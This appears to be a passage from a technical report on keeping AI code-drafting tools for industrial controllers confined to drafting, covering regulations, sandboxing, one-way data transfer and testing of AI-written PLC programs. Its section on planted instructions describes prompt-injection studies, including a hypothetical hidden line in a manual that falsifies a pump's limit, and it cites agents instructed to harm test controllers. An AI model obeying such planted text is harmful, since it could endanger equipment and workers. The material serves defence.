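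- **CM-5(4), dual authorisation.** Two qualified people must approve and carry out a change to selected components. Both must be able to judge whether the change correctly implements what the organisation approved, and both are accountable for it.

AC-5 and CM-3 are in the standard sets of controls for moderate-impact and high-impact systems. Dual authorisation isn't in any of the standard sets, so an organisation has to add it. This is unfortunate, because it is the control closest to the arrangement in this report. It refers to qualified, accountable people, so it would be hard to count an AI model as one of the two.

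In SP 800-82, which is guidance, Stouffer and colleagues adapt the catalogue to plants. For sites with too few staff to separate every role, they suggest other safeguards, such as more auditing, and advise care before one person takes on several critical roles. This advice fits the site with a single controls engineer.

### Evidence of changes to machines in the EU

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the EU's Machinery Directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It mainly binds manufacturers who place machinery on the EU market, but someone who later makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. A substantial modification, which can be a software change, is roughly one that the manufacturer didn't foresee and that creates a hazard or raises a risk enough to need new protective measures.

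Section 1.1.9 of Annex III requires machinery to collect evidence of legitimate or illegitimate intervention in its safety-relevant software, and of modifications to that software or its configuration. The machinery must also be able to identify the installed software it needs to operate safely. Section 1.2.1 requires a log of interventions and of safety software versions uploaded since the machinery entered service, with each entry kept for five years.

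These records would help an investigator find out when the delay on line 2 changed, but they wouldn't necessarily show who approved the 8-second delay or whether anyone compared it with the pump's 6-second limit. The regulation does not require a separate approver for each change. It does cover some AI, namely safety components that use machine learning and can alter their own behaviour. A tool that drafts ordinary code for an engineer is not such a component, but the machine that runs the code must still meet the regulation.

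### The joint guidance on AI

The most relevant official document on AI is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is meant for owners and operators of critical infrastructure and covers machine learning, language models and AI agents. The guidance imposes no requirements and does not change existing legal duties.

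CISA and its partners give different advice depending on how directly the AI influences the plant. For "more passive AI systems", they suggest that operators and engineers put the system's recommendations through the plant's existing change management process. Their example is a model that reads plant data and recommends when to take equipment out of service for maintenance, but cannot write anything back.

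A drafting tool fits this category as long as it can only draft. Its version of the pump program is in effect a recommendation, and would go through the same hazard assessment, review and authorisation as an engineer's version. Plants therefore don't need a second approval system for AI, but their existing process has to be good enough. At Taum Sauk, one person made and tested each change, so there would have been no process for reviewing the tool's recommendation.

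For active systems that directly influence control, the agencies advise caution because problems can escalate before operators notice them. If AI is actively updating control logic, they want points at which a human can intervene, and they name three ways to create them: safety thresholds, alternative sensor output and state changes. The guidance doesn't work these out for a particular machine, but for an AI system that adjusts the pump's delay they might look like this:

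- **Safety threshold.** The system stops and calls an engineer if it wants a delay above 10 seconds on line 1 or 5 seconds on line 2.
- **Alternative sensor.** The motor's current suggests that the pump is running without liquid even though the flow sensor reports flow, so the system hands the decision to an operator.
- **State change.** The system can propose a new delay at any time, but the new value waits until the pump has stopped and an operator has confirmed it.

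An intervention point is a weaker safeguard than approval beforehand. The threshold on line 2 protects the pump only if someone entered the right number. The guidance's general term for this kind of oversight, "human in the loop", doesn't specify which human, so the engineer who wrote the prompt could also be the one who confirms the result. The agencies want OT, IT and AI specialists, cybersecurity staff and senior leadership involved in governing these systems, but that is not a rule that someone else must approve each change.

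The guidance is firmest about safety decisions. It warns that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can produce plausible but false information. It concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". It also says that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a safety decision. Authorising a change to an interlock surely does. But if an engineer asks a tool for "a suitable no-flow delay" and it writes 8 seconds, the tool has arguably made a safety decision while drafting. The sensible reading is that the number is a proposal until a person who knows the pump accepts it. The reviewer therefore needs to know that the tool chose the number.

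The agencies also want logs to identify the AI separately from users and machines, so that investigators can trace its decisions. If a tool acts through the engineer's account, an ordinary log attributes everything to the engineer. A separate identity would show that the tool wrote the line 2 change and the engineer submitted it, but it wouldn't limit what the tool can do.

CISA and its partners advise operators to negotiate contracts in which vendors explain their AI features in detail, and to specify when the operator can switch those features off. They also want vendors to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Since the makers of Eigen, Conductor and similar tools have published little about who approves a change, negotiating the contract may be an operator's best way to find out.

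The guidance fits drafting tools imperfectly. It places language models mainly in business networks, perhaps working on data exported from the plant, whereas Eigen works inside the engineering software. The guidance appeared in December 2025, more than four months before Siemens put Eigen on general sale. It does anticipate devices with AI capabilities "for engineering and modifying control", and it warns that vendors might not reveal functions that alter standard engineering workflows. It also acknowledges that current AI standards mostly suit office IT. Its preference for pushing data out of the plant network, so that the AI needs no standing access inside, concerns network design.

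### The zero-trust guidance

CISA published *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* in April 2026 with the US departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI. It is more useful than the AI guidance on approving a change, though it doesn't mention AI. Zero trust is a security approach in which a system doesn't trust users or devices just because they are inside the network, and keeps checking who is asking for access and why. The guide is also advisory, and is mainly for US government organisations, though any organisation with OT can use it.

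The guide recommends that all changes go through formal management of change. A typical review board assesses a proposal for engineering, safety, physical limits (such as size and power), operations, and maintenance. Management authorises the change only after these reviews are complete. The engineering review is a peer review, a term that usually means review by a colleague of the drafter. Together, peer review and management authorisation come close to the separation this report describes, though the guide doesn't explicitly bar the drafter from also being the authorising manager.

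CISA also recommends a full system backup immediately before and after any configuration change, so that an engineer can see what changed and restore the old version. For critical systems, the guide recommends multifactor authentication to restrict changes to firmware or logic, so that a stolen password is not enough. Physical access is a common second factor in plants. A tool that runs on the workstation while the engineer is logged in may not have to pass either check, so multifactor authentication protects better against an outside attacker than against a tool that misreads a request.

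The guide acknowledges that some plants still let operators share privileged accounts. This undermines separation of duties, because a shared login can't show whether the drafter and the approver were different people. Where the equipment allows it, CISA suggests storing the passwords for these accounts in a protected vault and granting privileged access only when needed and for a limited time. It also says emergency access must be available, through accounts that expire and leave a detailed record.

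### Is the AI tool a drafter?

None of these documents settles whether an AI tool counts as a drafter. The binding rules place duties on employers, grid companies and manufacturers, not on software tools, so they establish who is legally responsible but not who may approve a change. If a plant's procedure requires "a person other than the author" to approve a change, an engineer could claim that the AI is the author and approve the draft personally. If the procedure treats the AI as a tool, like a compiler, the engineer is the author and someone else must approve the change.

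A plant can close this gap by adding one sentence to its own procedure, stating that both the tool and its user count as drafters. None of the documents above prevents this.

| Question | Mandatory | Advisory for most plants | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must someone authorise a change? | Yes for processes that the OSHA rule covers, and for certain changes to high-impact and medium-impact grid systems under NERC's standard | CISA's zero-trust guide: yes, for all OT changes | Who may authorise, and whether a standing authorisation can cover an AI tool |
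| Must the approver be someone other than the drafter? | Not clearly, for a private plant's ordinary controller program; US federal agencies must separate the duties they identify | SP 800-53 and IEC 62443 offer dual approval; IEC 61511 requires an independent assessor for safety systems | Whether the engineer who wrote the prompt can be the second person |
| Must the plant keep evidence of the change? | NERC: documented changes; EU: evidence of intervention in safety-relevant software, from January 2027 | CISA: full backups before and after | Whether the evidence must show why someone chose a value |
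| Must records identify the AI tool? | No specific duty in these rules | CISA and partners: log the AI under a separate identity | Whether the tool counts as a drafter |
| May a language model make safety decisions? | No specific ban in these rules | CISA and partners: almost certainly not | Whether choosing a value in a draft is a safety decision |

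## How can an AI tool be confined to drafting?

The rules leave most of this separation for the plant to build. It can do so with a drafting environment, a workspace where an AI tool can read and edit copies of engineering artifacts but cannot write to production controllers. It may be a separate computer or a virtual machine. The important choices are which files it holds, which accounts can use it and which networks it can reach.

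### Building the environment

For the pump change on line 1, the steps would look like this:

1. Export a copy of the baseline. An engineer copies the approved line 1 program and records its hash, so that anyone can later tell which version the draft started from. If the controller isn't running its baseline, the engineer has to sort that out first. The line 2 program stays out of the workspace, so a tool that misreads the request has no second program to change. The engineer could still export the wrong line.

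2. Remove passwords and unneeded plant data. Project files can contain controller passwords, network addresses and recipes. CISA and its partners warn that network diagrams, asset inventories and logic diagrams keep their value to attackers for a long time. The pump's 12-second limit should stay, because the tool can't respect a limit that nobody gave it. Placeholder addresses are often better than blanks, since the project still has to compile.

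3. Give the tool its own identity. It gets a separate account instead of the engineer's login, with no rights on any production controller. Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) covers privilege risks of this kind. According to GovCIO Media's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems*, the recommendation is for each agent to have a distinct identity with its own keys and certificates. The log should also name the engineer who gave the tool the task.

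4. List the files and functions the tool may use. For this job it may read the line 1 program, the pump's data sheet and the site's coding rules. It may edit only the block that contains the timer, and it may compile and simulate. The environment blocks everything else. The list has to name individual functions, because one connection can offer many of them. In the research system that *SemaPLC* (2026) describes, a single tool server offers compilation together with program loading, execution control and the forcing of inputs, which overrides what the sensors report.

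5. Block every route to production controllers. The plant network is the obvious one, but there are also remote-desktop sessions, shared folders that a plant workstation reads automatically, and memory cards that someone later puts into a controller. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PLCBench*, found that AI agents with instructions to cause harm, and only network access to real test controllers, had a lasting effect on the simulated process in 75 of 240 attempts.

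6. Let work leave only as a change request. The request contains the changed files, the hash of the starting version, the intended target and the name of the engineer. Once the engineer submits it, any further edit requires a new request. An engineer or a script then puts the changed block into a complete copy of the baseline, with the real addresses restored, and produces the diff.

This is a lot of work for one timer, but most of it only has to be done once, because a script can do the exporting and stripping and the plant can reuse the same list for similar jobs. A small site could start with a spare computer that isn't connected to the plant network. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks, so a first project might be an operator screen rather than an interlock.

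### Who may do what

The limits have to cover people as well as the tool.

| | Read | Edit | Compile | Simulate | Approve | Install on a production controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool | Listed copies | Listed copies | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Drafter | Yes | Copies | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Approver | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, for other people's changes | No |
| Release account | Approved versions | No | Only if installation requires it | No | No | Yes, the approved version on its named target |

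The approver cannot edit the draft, because correcting even a small mistake would make the approver one of its drafters. A draft with a mistake has to go back to the drafter instead. The approver may compile and simulate the draft to check it without relying on the drafter's results.

The drafter's row ends in "No" because if the drafter's account could install changes, a tool that gained access to that account could install them too, and the limits on the tool's own account would protect much less. Engineers will probably object most to this restriction, since many of them have loaded their own code for years.

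To fit the table, the Fraunhofer prototype from Kersting and Benndorf would need its deployment action removed, so that a conversation could end only in a change request.

### Why the limits belong outside the model

A language model only produces text, and other software carries out the actions that text requests, such as opening a file or contacting a network address. A plant can add a check just before that software acts. The check compares the requested action with the list and ignores any reasons in the model's output. The line 2 program therefore stays closed even if the output includes a convincing but false claim that it is part of the job. No such check enforces a rule in the prompt, like Lemkin's code freeze.

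NVIDIA's OpenShell is software of this kind. It runs each agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, while a supervisor program outside the sandbox checks the agent's network requests. For some types of traffic, the supervisor can allow reads and block writes through the same interface. The supervisor also keeps the real passwords outside the sandbox and inserts one only after a request has passed the checks. Because the model never receives the passwords, it can't repeat them in a draft or a log.

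Someone still has to control the sandbox's rules. According to NVIDIA's documentation, OpenShell fixes its limits on files and processes when it creates the sandbox, but an operator can change the network rules while the agent is running. NVIDIA presents these live updates as a convenience, and says that new permissions take effect as developers approve them and that OpenShell records every decision to allow or deny. This suits a programmer whose agent needs another software library, but in a plant, a hurried engineer could open a route to a controller as easily as clicking through a confirmation window.

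The person who prompts the tool therefore shouldn't be able to widen its access. Whoever is responsible for the plant network could control the rules instead. NVIDIA suggests keeping them in a file under version control, and the plant could then review changes to that file like any other engineering change. OpenShell also includes a program that uses formal logic to check whether the permissions stay within a boundary, such as "no sandbox may contact the controller network". This check can find mistakes in the rules, but it can't detect changes to the physical network, such as a newly connected cable.

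### The Rockwell and NVIDIA demonstration

On 3 December 2026, Rockwell Automation (2026) announced a demonstration with NVIDIA that combined several of these parts. An AI agent writes PLC code on an industrial computer alongside Studio 5000 and sends no plant data or code to an outside cloud. The agent uses Nemotron, an open NVIDIA model that Rockwell trained further for industrial work. FactoryTalk Conductor manages the agent, and OpenShell controls which files, networks, credentials and systems it can reach.

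OpenShell denies access by default, so the agent receives only the access an approved task requires. For the pump, that might be permission to read the exported line 1 program and edit a copy of it. If the agent then requested the line 2 program, OpenShell could block the request and record it for review. But if the agent wrote 80 seconds instead of 8 in the line 1 copy, OpenShell would allow the edit, because editing that file is part of the task, and the mistake would go to the reviewer.

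The only account of the demonstration comes from the vendors. Rockwell's announcement contains no test results on how often the code compiled or whether anyone tried to get past the limits. Rockwell also doesn't explain who approves a task, or whether the agent can use the download function in Studio 5000. So the demonstration suggests that a plant could run a confined drafting tool on its own hardware, but it is weak evidence that this particular combination is secure.

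"Offline" could also mislead a buyer. Rockwell uses the word to mean working without an external cloud, but a computer with no internet connection can still be on the same network as the controllers. Rockwell says it wants to bring AI closer to where industrial work takes place, which makes such a connection more likely. Buyers should ask which addresses on the plant's network the agent's computer can reach.

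### One-way transfer out of the plant

Even an offline tool needs up-to-date copies of the programs. The plant side can push these copies out, as CISA and its partners prefer. Letting the drafting environment log in to the plant network to fetch them is easy, but it creates a permanent way in. For data that has to reach business networks, CISA and its partners recommend one-way transfer and audited staging buffers, which are intermediate storage with a record of what passed through.

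In the pump example, a server on the plant network could strip the passwords from each baseline every night and send the result to a staging server outside. The drafting environment reads from the staging server and never opens a connection towards the plant. A firewall rule can enforce this one-way flow, or a data diode can enforce it physically, with a transmitter on the plant side and only a receiver on the other. The diode costs more, but a configuration mistake can't reverse the flow. Because the receiving side can't report a damaged file, the sender should include a hash of each file to check against.

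The finished change request should return as a file that someone scans for malware and imports into the review system, because a live return connection would undo most of the benefit. The tool's copy of the program may be a day old when work starts. This is harmless for a timer change if someone checks the starting hash against the current baseline before approval. An engineer investigating a fault may want the tool to see live sensor values, but a recording is often enough, and the plant could send out a recording of last week's false stops the same way it sends the program.

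### When one program both edits and downloads

The software that compiles PLC code usually also downloads it to the controller, often under a single licence, and the plant may have no way to remove the download function. An AI tool can hardly do without this software, because each manufacturer has its own version of Structured Text. Kersting, Rummel and Benndorf (2025) point out in *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents* that a timer written for Siemens' TIA Portal won't compile for a Mitsubishi iQ-R controller.

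The most dependable solution is to install a second copy of the software on a computer that has no route to the controllers, so the button for sending changes to them cannot work. This may require another licence, but it is better than relying on permission settings inside the software, which vary between makers and may change with an update.

Another option is to let the tool reach only a compilation server, so that it gets the compiler's feedback without access to the rest of the engineering software. Kersting and colleagues built a compilation server for Mitsubishi code that receives a program, compiles it and returns the errors. In one set-up, their assistant could then correct the code, with at most three compilation attempts.

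Some assistants can also choose the target controller. Packaging World's *Rockwell Automation’s FactoryTalk Design Studio Adds Generative AI Copilot* describes a chat panel where an engineer can tell the assistant to allocate new code to a particular controller, and the assistant adds it to that controller's default task. This happens in the project, so it's still drafting. But if the assistant picks the controller for line 2 instead of line 1, the draft will contain working code for the wrong pump. The engineer should enter the target separately in the change request, and the environment should reject any draft that changes another controller's files.

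### Cloud-hosted assistants

A cloud-hosted assistant needs a connection out of the site and sends at least some of the plant's code to another company. CISA and its partners advise plants to avoid sharing sensitive data with AI models, especially externally hosted ones, and to ask vendors whether a product can run on site. Rockwell Automation plans to let Conductor customers choose between its hosted AI services and a model of their own.

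An engineer can use a cloud-hosted model without giving it a route to the controllers. Software on the engineer's computer normally carries out the model's actions, so the local limits still apply. The drafting environment can block every outside address except the vendor's. It can't control what happens to the code once the vendor has it, so sensitive details have to be removed before the upload.

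A local model may not write much worse code than a large commercial one. Kersting and colleagues gave 100 programming tasks to a small local model that they had trained further and that could search Mitsubishi's documentation. Its code compiled 86 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 with the same kind of search. Without the extra training, the local model reached only 25 percent, even with the search. The trained model needs about 10 GB of graphics memory, so an ordinary engineering laptop may be able to run it.

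The search behind the 86 percent figure used an OpenAI model to find relevant passages, so that result was not fully offline. Without any search, the trained local model reached 73 percent. All of these figures measure only whether the code compiled.

### Planted instructions in manuals and comments

Small local models may also be vulnerable to malicious instructions planted in their input. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, asked five language models to turn industrial documents, such as supplier offers, maintenance notes and safety data sheets, into structured summaries and forms. They put malicious instructions either in the document or at the end of the prompt. The instructions worked in 65.1 percent of all 3,000 trials, and in 57.0 percent of the trials where they were in the document.

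The choice of model made the largest difference. A Claude Sonnet model followed the planted instructions in 10.7 percent of trials, compared with 55.8 percent for GPT-4o and between 83.8 and 89.7 percent for three small open models. A plant that runs a small model locally to protect its code might therefore be using a tool that is easier to manipulate. Watson and colleagues didn't test Nemotron or any PLC product, so a plant would have to run the same test on the model it intends to use.

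Instructions to replace a true fact with a false one worked best, and even the Claude model followed 45 percent of them. Watson and colleagues suggest that such an instruction looks like an ordinary user correction. In the pump example, a hidden line in a manual could state that the line 2 pump tolerates 16 seconds without flow. The tool might then draft an 8-second delay and cite the manual. The study used artificial documents and counted successes by searching the output for telltale text, so its percentages don't predict how often this would happen with controller code.

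Planted instructions are rare on the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses that found such instructions on about 11,700 pages, or roughly one in 100,000. About 70 percent of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. A drafting tool rarely needs the open web, so an industrial plant can avoid most of this risk by blocking the tool's access to it. Manuals, supplier files and old code comments are harder to exclude because the tool needs them.

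Confinement prevents a manipulated tool from installing anything, but the draft can still be wrong. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) makes the general point that planted text can steer a model without breaking any access rule. Here, the tool is allowed to draft changes to the timer, so drafting a wrong one would break no rule.

The plant can make such a draft easier to catch. It can convert manuals to plain text, which exposes much of the hidden text to whoever checks them, and require the tool to give a source for every number. Watson and colleagues recommend comparing several sources. For the pump, the approver could look up the limit in the maintenance records or ask the manufacturer, instead of opening the manual the tool used.

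Comments also need checking. If a planted comment gets into an approved program, it becomes part of the baseline, and the tool will read it again in every later export. Removing all comments would solve this, but they often explain why an engineer chose a value, so it is probably better to keep them and include every changed comment in the diff.

### Test controllers that an agent may program

A simulation on an office computer may not reproduce a controller's timing, which is a good reason to let an agent load its drafts onto a real controller. The trade site RadioRadar reports a claim by Erqos, which makes a small controller that costs less than $200, that an AI agent wrote a program for a water purification system, loaded it onto the controller and fed it simulated sensor signals. Erqos says the program passed all 31 tests and the whole process took 18 minutes without human help. The agent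 also wrote the specification and the test plan, so the tests were not an independent check.

A test controller must have no connection to live equipment, such as a pump or valve that is in use. Its outputs can go to lamps or a simulator instead. It also needs its own network and passwords. CISA and its partners recommend starting on infrastructure built for testing and moving to realistic non-production hardware later. They add that virtual controllers can speed up testing when it doesn't have to model physical effects.

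Testing on spare controllers can easily let an agent's unapproved changes reach production. If a plant uses the spare for line 1 as a test unit, the agent's last experiment may still be in its memory when the working controller fails and a technician installs the spare. The plant should either keep its spares out of testing or erase them and load the approved version before they go back on the shelf.

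### Checking that the isolation works

A diagram of the intended network is not enough to show that an AI tool is confined. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during misconfigured tests. The following month the Australian Signals Directorate warned that poorly enforced boundaries increase the risk that agents will act in unsafe or unexpected ways.

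Someone other than the person who built the environment should try to contact each production controller from inside it and from the test controller's network. That person should also try to open a file that isn't on the tool's list. Each attempt should fail and leave an entry in the log. The plant should repeat these tests after any change to the firewall, the engineering software or the AI tool. If an attempt succeeds, the plant should switch the tool off until someone has blocked that access.

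## What can tests show about an AI-written draft?

A confined tool can still test its own draft dozens of times before anyone else looks at the draft. The checks range from rereading the request to running the program on a spare controller. A draft can pass most of them and still be wrong for the pump, so an approver needs to know what each result means.

### Rereading the request and compiling

A specification review compares the code with the written request. In SemaPLC, the research system from the appliance maker Midea and the robot maker KUKA, the language model does this with a checklist that developers wrote. According to *SemaPLC*, the checklist covers whether the program calls its function blocks in every scan, whether the code sets every output, and what happens when a value is exactly at its limit. The review can find an output that the code never sets, which a compiler would accept.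 But the model is checking its own work, so a pass means only that the draft matches how the model interpreted the request.

Compiling the draft is a more objective check, but a narrower one. A compiler checks that the syntax is valid, the data types match and the names exist, but it will accept `T#80s` where `T#8s` was intended. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* ran AI-written programs for 301 tasks alongside hidden reference programs and compared the outputs after every scan. About 84 percent of the programs compiled, but only 72 percent behaved like the reference. When programs were generated without repair or testing, the gap was under 4 percentage points for tasks whose reference program had at most 20 lines, and 24 points for those with more than 80.

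A test can also miss faults by checking the outputs too rarely. One program in those experiments moved bits through a register in the wrong order, so its outputs were wrong for two scans until a reset happened to correct them. Of 157 programs that behaved incorrectly, a test of the final scan alone missed 98, and a test of every fifth scan missed 34. A pump test that reads the output once a second could likewise miss a command that drops out for 10 milliseconds.

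### Proving that something never happens

An ordinary test tries particular inputs. Model checking, a common kind of formal verification for PLC code, searches all the combinations that a mathematical model of the program allows. *PLCverif* (2022), which describes a tool from the physics laboratory CERN, recommends it for requirements that an unsafe state can never occur, which testing can hardly establish. For line 2, an engineer could ask for a proof that the pump never stays on for more than 6 seconds without flow. The 8-second draft would fail, and the checker would return a sequence of inputs that causes the failure. If the engineer had also written 8 seconds in the requirement, the draft would pass.

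A failed proof can also mean that the property is wrong or incomplete, as *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software* (2022) points out. Some programs have too many possible states for a checker to finish.

Timers also make programs harder to check. Midea and KUKA used PLCverif to check programs that SemaPLC had written. In a pool of 1,293 programs, 32 contained timers, and PLCverif did not decide any of their 174 properties, mainly because of unsupported code patterns and failed translations into the mathematical model. For programs with neither timers nor decimal numbers, it decided about three quarters of the properties. The same set-up might therefore return "undecided" for the pump change, which is neither a pass nor evidence of a fault.

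Other set-ups can handle timers under certain conditions. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025) used PLCverif on code with a timer by giving every scan the same fixed length. Some checkers examine only a set number of scans, which must be large enough to cover the timer's full duration. At 10 milliseconds per scan, 500 scans cover only 5 seconds, so the check never reaches the moment when an 8-second timer expires.

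Dantas and colleagues built a checker, ESBMC-PLC, with its own model of timers. The model matched the timers of MATIEC, an open-source PLC compiler, in all 318,240 random scans they tried. This result depends on several preconditions, including that the delay doesn't change while the timer is counting. That precondition would fail if operators could change the pump's delay from a screen at any moment. Matching MATIEC also doesn't establish that the model matches a Siemens or Rockwell controller. Dantas and colleagues tested an extended version, ESBMC-PLC+, on only eight programs, though some included several timers.

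### How SemaPLC ties a result to a version

A test result applies to the version that someone tested. An AI tool may edit its draft twenty times in an hour, so it can easily end up reporting a pass that belongs to an earlier version. SemaPLC, which dates from August 2026, deals with this in its main loop:

1. The system looks up the project's existing names, block interfaces and conventions, and the model writes the code.
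2. It runs the specification review, the compiler and a runtime test. A reported pass counts only if the session's log confirms it.
3. If a check fails, the model repairs the draft using the error report. Each check allows at most two repairs, and an edit doesn't reset the count.
4. After any edit, the system discards every earlier verdict and repeats all the checks.
5. The system delivers the file only if its hash matches the last successful build and the log contains a test with forced inputs. If the draft still fails when the repairs or the budget run out, the system reports the task as incomplete.

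Step 4 repeats every check, even after a tiny edit, because repeating only the affected checks would require the model to predict which ones those are, and a small change to a starting value can affect several. Computer time costs little compared with an engineer's time, so repeating every check is a sensible rule for a plant too. An approval should also lapse after an edit, because it is hard to predict what the edit will affect.

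The runtime test in step 5 uses a separate copy of the program, with additions that let the system force inputs. The delivered file is tied to the build by the hash and to the test session by the log. A plant that copies this method should also record the hash of the test copy and keep the diff between that copy and the delivered file.

Midea and KUKA tried SemaPLC with seven language models. On 117 stand-alone tasks, a formal checker tested each program against properties that the system had not seen, and a program passed if it satisfied at least 80 percent of them. SemaPLC's mean pass rate was 72.6 percent, compared with 63.9 percent for Agents4PLC, the best of three earlier systems. This threshold is lenient for plant use, because a program with five properties, about the average here, could violate one and still pass. However, properties that the checker could not decide counted against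 a program, so some of the programs that failed may have been correct.

The other 65 tasks required code that works inside an existing project. A runtime score out of 100 measured how closely the program's outputs matched those of a hidden reference program. SemaPLC averaged 52.2, while the best earlier system, AutoPLC, averaged 31.4. The score excluded alarm and fault outputs, which a plant would want to test. SemaPLC's advantage was much smaller with the strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, where it scored 65.4 and Agents4PLC scored 63.6.

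To see what each check contributed, Midea and KUKA added them one at a time with a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

| Checks in use | Programs that compile in the project | Mean runtime score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 23.1 |
| Specification review | 70.8% | 30.3 |
| Specification review and compilation | 83.1% | 43.7 |
| Specification review, compilation and runtime tests | 84.6% | 54.1 |

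A program that doesn't build scores zero, so part of the improvement comes from getting more programs to run. The runtime tests hardly changed how many programs compiled, but they raised the score by another 10.4 points. Most of the remaining wrong values came from scenarios that pushed an input past its limit. These results come from one model and one order of adding checks, without repeated runs, so the size of each step is uncertain.

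A task from a coking refinery shows what a runtime test can find. The requirement called for a setpoint of 500 when flow was low and 2500 when the flow transmitter failed. SemaPLC's draft compiled but used one fixed value for both conditions, so when the test forced low flow, the program gave 2500 instead of 500. The model corrected the selection, and the system compiled the program and ran the runtime checks again. The test could catch this mistake because the requirement specified the correct value.

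*SemaPLC* also reports that AI assistance cut PLC development time by an average of 45 percent. This figure comes from the company's internal project reports, and the paper does not give the number of projects or the method of measuring time.

### The same plants without running the code

The 65 project tasks came from an earlier study at ABB. In *Spec2Control*, Koziolek, Braun and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn prose descriptions of ten plants into function block diagrams, graphical programs built by connecting ready-made blocks. They compared the results with expert-reviewed diagrams. With GPT-5, 98.6 percent of the connections for the main control strategies were correct, as were 168 of 173 alarm settings (97.1 percent). In the other five, the model had invented a value or missed one given in the description.

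These figures measure something different from SemaPLC's much lower 52.2. Koziolek and colleagues compared selected parts of a diagram and did not simulate the result, whereas a SemaPLC program had to build, run and produce matching outputs. The ABB comparison also left out the Boolean expressions, timers and arithmetic between the main blocks, which the researchers call glue logic, because there are many valid ways to write it. The pump's no-flow timer would probably count as glue logic, so the 98.6 percent is weak evidence that a draft would get it right.

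Koziolek and colleagues estimate that their system saves 94 to 96 percent of engineering time. They exclude the time spent checking that a diagram does what the description requires, because engineers need to do that with or without AI. They put this review at a median of 42.8 minutes per section. If review time is included in the totals both with and without AI, their estimates give a still large saving of about 63 to 72 percent, and review takes up nearly all the remaining human time. For safety, they rely on well-tested blocks and on the simulation and factory acceptance tests that plants already carry out before deployment.

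### Simulation with a model of the plant

SemaPLC's runtime tests force inputs and check the outputs. In a real plant, the outputs also change the inputs, which can expose faults that don't appear when the inputs are forced.

Suppose another line in the pump program switches the pump on whenever an operator's start request is present. A test forces "pump running" and "no flow" for 8 seconds, and the pump command goes off, as it should. On the plant, the pump would stop, so the "running" signal would disappear and the timer would reset. The start request would then switch the pump back on, and it could repeatedly run without liquid for 8 seconds at a time. The forced test can't reveal this because its "running" signal never changes.

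Recordings have a similar limit. Last week's data show that the old program stopped the pump after 5 seconds, but not whether liquid would have arrived after 7 seconds.

After each scan, a plant model works out what the program's outputs would do to the equipment and calculates the next sensor readings. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test programs for moving machinery and handling materials. It has 100 tasks, with 473 combinations of task and operating conditions such as starting positions and response times. In one typical failure, a program signals a gripper to close, waits a fixed time and raises the lift. If the gripper is a little slow, though still within its specified range, the lift goes up without the workpiece.

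When GPT-5.5 wrote programs without any tools, it completed 83.96 percent of the easy cases and 24.51 percent of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. GPT-5.5 broke a safety rule in 16 of its 889 successful cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 71 of 758. A plant that tested only whether the job was finished would have accepted those runs.

Kim and colleagues also adapted SemaPLC and three other systems to their tasks, all with GPT-5.5. None consistently improved on asking the model directly. The adapted SemaPLC completed 55.4 percent of cases, compared with 61.1 percent for a matching direct run, though a difference of that size could be chance. Of its 100 programs, 89 passed SemaPLC's own compile and runtime checks, but those 89 completed only 242 of their 414 cases and broke a safety rule in 81.

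This doesn't refute the SemaPLC results, because Kim and colleagues used their own adaptation with limited budgets, and SemaPLC had improved least over earlier systems on the project tasks when it used GPT-5.5. But it is a good reason not to treat a pass on a tool's internal checks as evidence about the plant.

The simulation also has limits. Kim and colleagues tested it with 542 deliberately faulty programs, and each triggered the rule meant to catch it. They did not compare the simulated equipment with measurements from real machines, and they left out contact forces and deformation. A model of line 1 would be only as accurate as its estimate of how long liquid takes to reach the sensor. If the estimate is 7 seconds but the liquid takes 9 on a cold morning, a delay that still causes false stops will pass the simulation.

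### When the code and the tests share a mistake

In one PLCWorld task, a program must release a workpiece onto a receiver, and a sensor signal then confirms that the receiver has it. Agents4PLC produced code that required this signal before opening the gripper, but the signal could come only after the gripper had opened. The gripper therefore stayed closed for all 1,600 scans under each of the three test conditions.

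The program nevertheless passed its formal checks, because Agents4PLC had also written the properties to prove, and they contained the same misreading of the signal. It had derived them from the task description without access to the code, but this separation did not prevent the shared mistake, since the same language model had produced both the code and the properties from the same text.

Writing the tests separately from the code still helps. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* describes a system that first writes tests in a separate conversation with the model, then generates several programs, repairs those that don't compile and uses the tests to choose among them. The system raised the share of correct programs from 74.63 to 83.31 percent, partly through the repairs. Such tests can catch a slip in one version of the code, but they are much less likely to catch a wrong assumption about the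 plant that the model makes in every conversation.

An independent test takes its expected result from a source other than the draft. A maintenance engineer who has never seen the draft could look up the line 2 pump and write, "With no flow, the pump must stop within 6 seconds." The AI tool can turn that sentence into test code, as long as it can't change the number. The current baseline is another source. A script can feed the same inputs to the old and new programs and compare them after every scan. For the change on line 1, the only difference should be that the pump command stays on for up to 300 more scans when flow is absent. Any other difference is a side effect the drafter has to explain.

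People also write bad tests. PLC engineers examined the 117 stand-alone tasks that Midea and KUKA had taken from the earlier benchmark and found defects in the test properties of 43. The problems found there and in later review included wrong constants, contradictions and properties that any program would satisfy.

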